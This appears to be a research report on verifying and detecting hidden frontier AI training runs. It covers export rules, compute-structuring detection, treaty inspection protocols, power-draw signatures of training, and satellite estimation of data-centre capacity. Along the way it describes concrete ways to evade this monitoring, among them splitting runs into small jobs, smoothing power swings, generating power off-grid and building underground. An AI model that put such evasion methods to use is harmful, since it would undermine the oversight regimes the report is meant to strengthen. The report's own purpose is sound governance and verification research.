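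Export controls raised the question again. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the United States had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, narrowed this exception. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

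Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than fifty years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

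The rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. It also adds up the computing a customer gets from data centres that operate as one system. But it regulates who may use the chips and places few limits on what those users may compute. A licensed customer, or one from a country the rule doesn't cover, could still conceal a training run.

### Splitting a run into smaller jobs

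A customer who knew of a reporting threshold could try to stay below it by dividing a large run into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid money-laundering reports. The paper considers jobs that run one after another, jobs that run side by side and exchange results, and training disguised as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

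In this method, the provider measures each job's total operations, its speed, and the bandwidth between its servers. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as potentially training if it exceeds only one or two. It then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period, combining jobs that ran in sequence and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, an inspector investigates further.

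The threshold for flagging a single job has to be much lower than the legal limit, or a customer could avoid notice by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs at 10²⁴ operations if the legal limit is 10²⁶. They argue that disguise wouldn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the arithmetic and communication that training needs.

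Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, based on analysis rather than experiments. The public datasets of cloud workloads that researchers could use to test such methods don't resemble frontier training. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that all of them identify their customers, and that they share reports with each other or with a regulator. Sharing reports is politically the hardest of these conditions to meet, since it would require the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate.

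Another assumption is that the customer is in a hurry. The method is meant to prevent anyone from secretly training a frontier model within about 18 months, and Seferis and Fist treat a delay of three years or more as effectively safe because the frontier would have moved on by then. That is reasonable in an open race, but not under a treaty that has stopped everyone else, because the frontier would not move on.

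Seferis and Fist identify only one technical way that detection could fail, which is if training is split into separate jobs that exchange almost no data. Experiments with small models have already cut communication about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a regular and visible pattern of traffic in a frontier run, but recommend that governments watch this research closely.

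Very large customers are a more immediate difficulty. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that anyone below it would need at least three years for a frontier run. For 10²⁶ operations, that is about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. A company that runs a popular chatbot uses many times that number without training anything, so the method would flag it permanently. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would affect only a few companies. But the inspector would then have to work out how much of an enormous, mixed workload was training, and the method includes no way to do this. It is much better at catching large customers that hide their size than at detecting training by customers that are openly large.

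### Nvidia's monitoring requirement

Some monitoring of this kind is now spreading through the chip trade. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. The service was optional when NVIDIA described it in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

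Nvidia developed the software to help owners find faults and idle chips. Nvidia says the data it tracks includes power, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the condition of the links between chips. Heim and colleagues, and Seferis and Fist, would use much the same measurements to recognise training. However, the November announcement concerns smuggling and doesn't mention classifying workloads. The software collects only data about the machines. Its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered works on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips but not on the H100's generation.

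It also covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far, though companies that want more chips have a strong reason to accept it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a company with customers in Malaysia, who says the company will adopt the software if this helps get sales approved. A state that already has its chips has no such incentive, and the monitoring program runs on computers the operator controls. The software is therefore better evidence about companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia than about a government determined to cheat. Heim and colleagues list making workload classification robust to evasion as an unsolved problem.

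### A company hiding a run from its government

If an AI company owns its data centre, there is no independent provider to report what it trains there. SpaceXAI, for example, owns and uses Colossus 2. Other developers have close or exclusive partnerships with their cloud providers, which may be reluctant to report an important customer.

Heim and colleagues propose giving companies that supply their own computing the same duties as those that rent it out, so that nobody could avoid the rules by calling a training run internal. A regulator would then have records to examine, but the company under suspicion would have written them. Most research computing goes to experiments, so the company might be able to hide a very large run without omitting it, by recording it as many small experiments.

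If the government also wanted technical proof, it would need the same tools as treaty inspectors, ones that take measurements the company couldn't alter. Installing them would be easier for the government because it can order the company to accept them, whereas a foreign rival has to negotiate.

### A state using its own fleet

A state that wanted to train a model secretly could order its companies to cooperate and keep quiet. Foreign governments would still see the data centre. To learn what was happening inside, they would need spies, informants, or a treaty that gave them some access.

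Treaty proposals generally start with declarations, in which the operator reports every large job its chips have done. Inspectors then check that the jobs happened as described and that together they account for all the chips' time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this approach AI compute accounting. It recommends accounting for chips instead of electricity, because electricity has too many other uses.

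Yonadav Shavit set out an early and influential proposal for verifying training runs in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the operator which declared training run each fingerprint came from. They would then repeat parts of that run to check that it produced the model the operator claimed.

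Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an inspector can start from one saved copy, apply the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next. Suppose that 5% of these segments were false. The chance of finding at least one by checking *k* segments at random would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Sixty checks would give a chance of about 95%. If the run had a thousand segments, the inspectors would have repeated only 6% of it.

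This calculation holds only if inspectors can recognise a false segment when they rerun it. An operator might design code or data to pass the check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting this as an open research problem. Inference is difficult to check for another reason: running the same model on the same question can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless variation from a false declaration.

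The inspectors would also need to see the operator's most valuable secrets, including its models and training code. The proposed solution is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The operator can send in large amounts of data, but only a very small amount can come out, such as a pass-or-fail verdict. Nobody has yet built one for this purpose on the scale a treaty would need.

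### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Repeating declared jobs shows that those jobs took place. To find undeclared jobs, inspectors have to compare the amount of computing declared with the total the chips performed, which they could estimate using power meters and other sensors.

The estimate would have to be quite precise, because an error of 10% at Colossus 2 could hide an entire five-month run of Grok 4's size. Inspectors would also need to know how efficiently each declared job should have run. If the operator reported 35% utilisation for work that could have achieved 40%, it could have done the work in seven-eighths of the time, leaving an eighth of its computing capacity free. At Colossus 2, that is equivalent to about 184,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says more research is needed on how to estimate a job's best possible utilisation and the power it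 should draw.

Network taps would provide more detailed evidence by copying some of the data passing between chips, so that trusted computers can check whether it fits the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips.

Both sides would have reason to distrust the equipment. The operator might fear that a tap or sensor could spy on the site or sabotage it, while the inspectors might fear that the operator had tampered with the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using simple, open designs that both sides vet, restricting what the devices can transmit, and taking apart a random sample for inspection.

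AI chips could instead keep their own signed records of what they ran, which would offer the clearest view of the training. But both sides would have to trust the chips' security features, and these have a mixed history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel feature that had a high security certification. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

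*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) judged that a cheat could probably get around both the on-chip and the external methods until researchers had made substantial progress. It found a plausible way to address each problem it identified, but most of the equipment didn't exist yet. Because the methods are largely independent, using several imperfect ones together could still make hidden use risky.

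### Proving that no frontier training took place

A treaty that only banned frontier training might not need a full account of what a data centre did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes testing only for compartmentalization, a property that it argues inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. It describes protocols for checking whether all of a data centre's work has this property, without making the operator reveal confidential information or stop serving customers.

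The intuition is presumably that a chatbot can answer each person's question independently of everyone else's. Training has to combine results from many chips into one model. A data centre could therefore run inference in separate compartments, but a frontier training run divided in the same way would not work.

If the argument is right, inspectors could avoid several difficulties of compute accounting. For example, they wouldn't have to estimate how efficiently each job should have run, because spare chips would be little use for frontier training if they couldn't work together. The paper argues that its protocols would catch even a training algorithm designed to pass them.

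That is a strong claim, and it depends on how little communication frontier training needs. RL is a hard case because most of its computing is a form of inference. The results of the model's attempts at tasks still have to be combined to update it, but they may take up far less data than the corrections that chips exchange in pretraining. A protocol would have to limit communication tightly enough to prevent training while leaving enough for ordinary customers, some of whom send very long documents or run many AI agents that work together.

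## What electricity use gives away

Every data centre needs power, and the size of its load can help an observer find a secret one. How the load changes from second to second can help expose secret work inside a known data centre, because training and inference draw power differently.

### Before the power goes on

A large customer usually appears in a utility's records long before it uses any electricity, because the utility has to check whether its lines and power stations can carry the new load. The utility may also have to build a substation or a transmission line, which can take up to ten years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, gives that figure in a July 2025 white paper. Eubanks (2025) reproduces the figure in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, a filing with Missouri's utility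 regulator.

The size at which a customer attracts special scrutiny varies. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, wants a study of any new load of 75 MW or more, or 20 MW or more if the load is beside a power station. New York's operator studies loads of at least 10 MW at high voltage and at least 80 MW at lower voltages. Dominion, the utility that serves the world's largest concentration of data centres, in Virginia, has special sections for data centres in its request form. Dominion puts no more than 300 MW on one substation, so a 1 GW site there would need at least four substations.

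Missouri's regulatory staff want to go further. Eubanks recommends that the regulator review each large customer before the utility builds anything for it. The utility would have to file the customer's expected demand over the whole contract, proof that the customer controls the site, and a map of the connection.

These records are incomplete. New England's grid operator doesn't receive applications for retail service, which go to local utilities. The NERC white paper also warns that a single size threshold would encourage customers to build just below it. But a site large enough to repeat Grok 4's training in a few months would exceed most of these thresholds, and one the size of Colossus 2 would exceed them all many times over.

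### Why training makes the load swing

A running cluster draws a lot of power day and night. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that utilities compare planned with actual use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. At that resolution, the power draw of a long training run looks almost constant.

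A faster instrument, by contrast, shows the whole building's load swinging during training. In each training step, every chip works on its own share of the data and draws close to its maximum power. The chips then exchange their corrections to the model. None can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so their power falls towards its idle level while they wait. These swings add up because all the chips follow the same cycle, whereas the thousands of unrelated jobs in an ordinary data centre rise and fall at different times and largely cancel out.

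In the production data that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the fluctuation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second. Power drops further when the cluster pauses to save a copy of the model, then rises sharply tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

The swings in power draw can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW at full power, which sets a rough ceiling on the cluster's regular swing. The NERC white paper includes a recording of one 50 MW block of a training data centre starting a run. At its fastest, the load changed by nearly half the block's capacity in a quarter of a second.

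Engineers worry about these swings because power stations and long transmission lines have natural frequencies. A load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make the grid oscillate or damage a turbine's shaft. In 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the unit came off the grid. Data centres have since caused smaller oscillations. CIGRE USNC (2025), published by the American branch of an association of grid engineers, lists one event each at Dominion and ERCOT.

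Inference doesn't produce this pattern, so an inspector with a fast recorder could probably tell a large pretraining run from a busy chatbot if the operator made no effort to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state will make that effort, and they think it would be difficult to classify work from power alone. They are more hopeful if inspectors can see the operator's code for a while, since inspectors could then record the power use of known jobs.

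Hidden use of a small part of a large site is especially hard to spot from electricity use. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 84 MW of the site's 1,246 MW of IT power. If the rest of the site were openly training other models, an inspector would have to separate the hidden run's power swings from theirs. Power draw presumably also swings less regularly during RL than during pretraining, because RL spends much of its computing on inference.

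### Whether smoothing removes the swing

Utilities may limit how quickly a customer's load can change, so operators have good reasons other than secrecy to smooth their power use. Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to do it.

One way to keep a training run's power use steady is to fill the pauses in computation with useless arithmetic. A program that does this could hold chips at full power while slowing the training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy and tied up ordinary processors. Another way is to use a control built into Nvidia's GB200 chips that keeps power above a chosen floor. In a simulation based on a real training job, a floor at 90% of the chips' rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The last option is to install energy storage in the racks that charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute. This wastes little energy but requires extra equipment.

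The chip control can't remove the whole swing, because its floor can't go above 90% of rated power and brief peaks can still reach 110%. That leaves a range of at least 20% for each chip. A 100 MW job could not meet a utility's 10 MW limit on swings with this feature alone. Storage can meet tighter limits, but enough storage to cover the start and end of a run would be very expensive, so Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the methods. Nvidia has since combined power caps, energy storage and deliberate power burning in its GB300 racks, according to *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

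How long this equipment will last is less certain. Choukse and colleagues considered the GB200 feature's expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the power smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, and describes a software method that Oracle adopted instead.

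Smoothing can therefore greatly weaken the signature of training, perhaps enough to prevent a recorder outside the fence from detecting it. It does not reduce the average load, and two of the three methods increase it. Smoothing also makes the absence of a swing nearly worthless as evidence, because an honest company that wants to avoid disturbing the grid will have a smooth load too.

### What else draws as much power

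If the load no longer swings, an observer can use only its size and steadiness. These reveal less when many other customers have similar loads. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, with 40% utilisation.

| Steady load | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | About four years | Many data centres, factories and large campuses |
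| 100 MW | 100,000 | Just under five months | Large chip factories, cryptocurrency mines, smaller smelters |
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 | About two weeks | The largest aluminium smelters and AI data centres |

A utility would notice a 10 MW load but wouldn't find it unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above this size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. Paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses can also use this much power. At 1 MW, the load also starts to resemble that of supermarkets and cold stores.

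Among sites that draw 100 MW, cryptocurrency mines are the most similar to AI training sites, since they are also buildings full of specialised chips that run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. A site that could train Grok 4 would not stand out among them by power alone.

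A site's response to electricity prices helps distinguish cryptocurrency mining from AI training. Miners often cut their consumption when electricity is expensive, according to the NERC white paper, whereas an AI developer in a hurry would keep training. But a mine with a cheap fixed-price contract also has little reason to stop, so a constant load would justify little more than a closer look.

Smelters and chip factories also run continuously and can be very large. Aluminium smelting takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. Smelters are easier to rule out than cryptocurrency mines because they receive ore and ship metal. Steelworks with electric arc furnaces produce fast swings in power, but these are much more erratic than the swings from training.

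So few customers use close to 1 GW that an investigator could check each of them. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, reports that many new data centres and similar sites are between 500 MW and 1.5 GW, and that losing one suddenly can affect the grid as much as losing a large power station. A utility can't overlook a customer that large, but it may not know what the customer's chips are computing.

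### Generating power on site

An operator can avoid the utility by generating its own electricity, which removes the meter and the connection request. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and expect it to look less unusual as governments encourage data centres to supply their own power. But the generators leave traces of their own, which grow with the size of the site.

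Fuel deliveries can reveal a site that generates its own electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 200 MW at full load, including cooling and electrical losses. Diesel generators running at 35% efficiency would burn around 1.4 million litres a day to supply that, enough to fill about 45 large tanker lorries. A 10 MW site would need only about two lorries a day. Natural gas avoids the lorries but needs a pipeline and a supplier that can deliver large amounts without interruption.

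Off-grid power also makes the swings in power demand during training harder to manage. A continental grid spreads a 50 MW swing over hundreds of power stations, but a private plant has to absorb all of it. Choukse and colleagues warn that rapid swings are a particular problem on isolated grids. The operator would also need spare generators, because the site would lose power if its only source failed.

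The best-known example is in Memphis, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened the first Colossus in 2024 before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted. The company made up the difference with gas turbines and later applied for an air-pollution permit for 15 of them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. The county health department granted the permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

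In this case, outsiders with a small aircraft learned more about the power supply than the permit application revealed. This was easier because everyone already knew about the data centre, residents were complaining about the fumes, and the airspace was open. A state could silence the residents and keep aircraft away, but foreign satellites would still pass over the rows of turbines and their hot exhausts. The state would also have to buy or make the turbines, and few companies can build them at this size.

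A nuclear reactor would avoid both the exhaust and the constant deliveries, which makes Scher and Thiergart's remark about aircraft carriers relevant. Naval reactors are compact, run for years or decades without refuelling, and are built in factories that are already secret.

But only a handful of states build naval reactors, and most of the output of a carrier's reactors drives its propellers, so a version on land would need different generators. A reactor also produces roughly two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, on top of the heat from the chips. Rivals watch naval reactor programmes closely for military reasons. Such a state could still power a covert project about the size of Grok 4's cluster without obvious fuel traffic, but the option is much less useful to other states, to any company, or to a project that has to be ready in two years.

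### What each observer can see

A utility knows how much power a site uses, who pays for it and when the site began drawing it. The utility's regulator can demand these records and compare them with lists of declared data centres. An undeclared 100 MW site on the public grid is therefore very hard to hide from its own government, unless officials accept a false description of what the site does.

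Utilities know less about how these sites behave. The NERC white paper reports that grid operators have struggled to get information from large customers after disturbances, and that few of these customers have the fast recorders needed to capture swings in power demand from training. In July 2025, large customers were not required to register with NERC or follow its standards.

Data centres have begun to disturb the grid. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, many data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time. *Large Load Risk* (Henry) puts the drop in demand at roughly 3 GW. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts it at 3.8 GW and calls it the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

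Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year (ERCOT, 2026). NERC's drafts cover planning data, operating data and disturbance monitoring (NERC, 2026). They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

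If the commission approves them, American authorities should get much better data on large computing sites, possibly including the fast measurements that reveal training. But the data is meant for keeping the grid stable. NERC's 2026 alert on the same problem groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres, and a grid operator has no reason to ask which model a customer is training.

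A foreign intelligence service can get these records only by stealing them or through a source at the utility. National statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. A site that drew 1 GW all year would use about 9 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China consumes annually.

Anyone connected to the grid can measure its frequency, which is nearly the same everywhere and changes slightly when supply and demand fall out of balance. When demand from data centres in the eastern United States fell by about 1,500 MW in July 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.053 hertz, and a university in Tennessee recorded it. At that ratio, a change of 100 MW would move the frequency by less than 0.004 hertz, which ordinary fluctuations would easily mask. A regular rhythm in a site's power use is easier to detect than a single jump, and shows up better on a small grid.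 Even so, one reading wouldn't reveal where the site was, and smoothing its power use would weaken the rhythm further.

A foreign service learns most from substations and transmission lines, which are hard to conceal and whose capacity limits what a site can run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity supply. If analysts found a warehouse with a 200 MW connection and no generators of its own, they could estimate that about 145 MW was left for the computing equipment after cooling and electrical losses. That would run roughly 100,000 H100s, or enough of the newer chips at Colossus 2 to match roughly 170,000 H100s.

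## What satellites see of buildings, cooling and heat

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the chips produce it. A site with 100,000 H100s that draws 200 MW therefore needs equipment that can remove about 200 MW of heat. Most of this equipment stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can use satellite images of it to estimate how much computing the site could hold, even if they have never seen the site's power contract.

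Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Their appearance varies by location. Chinese substations, for example, are often indoors, with only the cables visible.

### From fans to chips

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower, which works by evaporating water, has a few much larger fans. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, measures their size, and compares them with products on the market. Epoch AI has collected specifications for hundreds of these, which show roughly how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove.

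Adding up the units gives the building's total cooling capacity. This is slightly more than its IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so Epoch AI divides by an overhead:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water capacity, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity falls between IT power and the site's total power, and Epoch AI assumes that Google's total is 1.2 times its IT power. The building could therefore run between 175 and 210 MW of computing equipment.

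The last step is to estimate the number of chips, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI works out which chips the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network.

The cooling estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, because the heat that a unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's errors have been smaller so far. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as one based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4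 of the true value.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Other evidence usually narrows the estimate. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of those sources were direct reports of the site's power, which a secret project wouldn't publish. An estimate from images alone would still show whether a site was big enough to investigate, but not whether it was 20% over a treaty limit.

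### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two well-known sites with what their owners and suppliers had published. The first is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024. A free, low-resolution image taken the day before already showed the site's outline and disturbed ground.

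In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. The frame seems to have neared completion only around August, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase alone.

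The second site is the original Colossus in Memphis, where the local utility had disclosed that one substation would supply about 150 MW. The images showed a second substation of roughly the same size, which suggested another 150 MW and matched the utility's plans. Estimates based on cooling equipment gave a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW, for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. An image from October 2025 also showed 12 gas turbines, within the 15 that the permit allowed.

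Images were most useful in Ajman because construction visibly changes a site. Once the roof is on, there is less to see, but analysts can go back to older images. The Federation of American Scientists points out that pictures of the foundations may reveal how many rows of servers the builders planned. A state that wants to hide a new site therefore has to worry about every image taken during construction, including those nobody examined at the time.

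### Measuring a Chinese site

A site in China is a harder test because it lacks the permits and utility statements available for American sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have little cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four completed buildings in the other two zones have far more cooling towers and chillers on their roofs.

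Some images also showed possible signs that these buildings were running. In one, what appeared to be water vapour was visible above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured ghost images around them. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in more than one place.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives dates and power estimates for each building. Together, the two sources show how to estimate computing capacity from rooftops.

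| Step | Main evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IT power the four buildings could support | Cooling equipment in images | 286 MW |
| IT power of the three running buildings | Signs of operation; reports that about 76% of server racks are occupied | 170 MW |
| Chips in those three buildings | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Computing capacity | Huawei's disclosures about chip performance | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

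Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring Horinger to about 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026.

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's present capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 13 months at the low end of that capacity range, or in three to four months at the high end.

A site's computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2. If Huawei had filled the same buildings with the chips used at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above. This partly supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a building.

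Even so, Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a large site in China and pick out the buildings that probably hold AI chips. But they didn't have to discover the site, because work on the land began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei published information about the servers, and the local government announced that one of the buildings was complete.

### Finding an unannounced site

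Measuring a known site requires a few good images, but finding an unknown one may require searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite imagery isn't well suited to finding unknown data centres, because even large ones may look too generic.

Epoch AI usually starts its satellite searches with a clue from another source. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch staff searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, they also came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. These searches were easier because they covered a small area and the companies reused familiar designs. A secret project could hide its general location and use an unfamiliar design.

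Some existing data centres, including those built to Amazon's standard design, also lack the obvious outdoor cooling fans that are the usual visual clue. One building of this design can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites with 44%. Its estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing exists.

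The gaps are partly deliberate, since Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. A company with more resources for studying Chinese sources has mapped many more sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centres in China with over 24 GW of capacity, although many presumably do ordinary computing. Earlier published estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of 15.

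Epoch AI's coverage is a minimum for what a government could find among sites that nobody is trying to hide. A single recent high-resolution image can cost a small research group hundreds or thousands of dollars. A major intelligence service has its own satellites, can photograph the same place repeatedly, and can use intercepted messages and informants to decide where to look. These percentages don't measure how well the same government would do against deliberate concealment.

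### An automated search

A computer program could search many more images than a person can. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit for reliable detection on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a change around that size, because large cooling towers and water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings that small need so much cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site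 fits in a shipping container.

The classifier's results are much less precise than they sound. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample. If there were 20, the classifier could have found them all and still miss up to 14% of such sites in general, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, that would fall to 3%. The result for small sites is even less certain, because a classifier that can find about half of them could still have missed all four in the sample.

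The practicality of a national search also depends on the false alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. With active concealment, the two can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

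### Seeing heat directly

Ordinary satellite images show how much heat a site could remove, while thermal images can show where it is giving off heat when the image is taken. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers 3.5 metres, fine enough to distinguish rooftop chillers from transformers and electrical yards. According to SatVu, the image shows which parts of the mine were active and which dormant.

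Thermal images could help detect a building that is secretly running while its owner describes it as unfinished or empty. But SatVu's announcement is partly an advertisement, and it doesn't compare the image with the mine's power use. SatVu also knew where to point the satellite. A thermal image also can't show whether the heat comes from mining or AI.

SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for further research, so there is no public record yet of how well thermal imaging can estimate their power. Military satellites may be better, but governments don't publish what those satellites can see.

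### Underground or inside another complex

A state could put a data centre underground, where satellites can't see the building, but the heat would still have to come out. A site with 100,000 H100s would produce 200 MW of heat. If air carried all of it away and warmed by 15°C, fans would have to move about 11,000 cubic metres of air every second. If water carried it away and warmed by 10°C, the site would need nearly five cubic metres of water a second, about the flow of a small river. Analysts could look for the warm exhaust or the warm water in thermal satellite images.

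Digging a large cavity also produces piles of rock and a lot of traffic. Using an existing mine would reduce this evidence or provide an innocent explanation for it. States have built large underground military sites, but most didn't have to get rid of hundreds of megawatts of heat.

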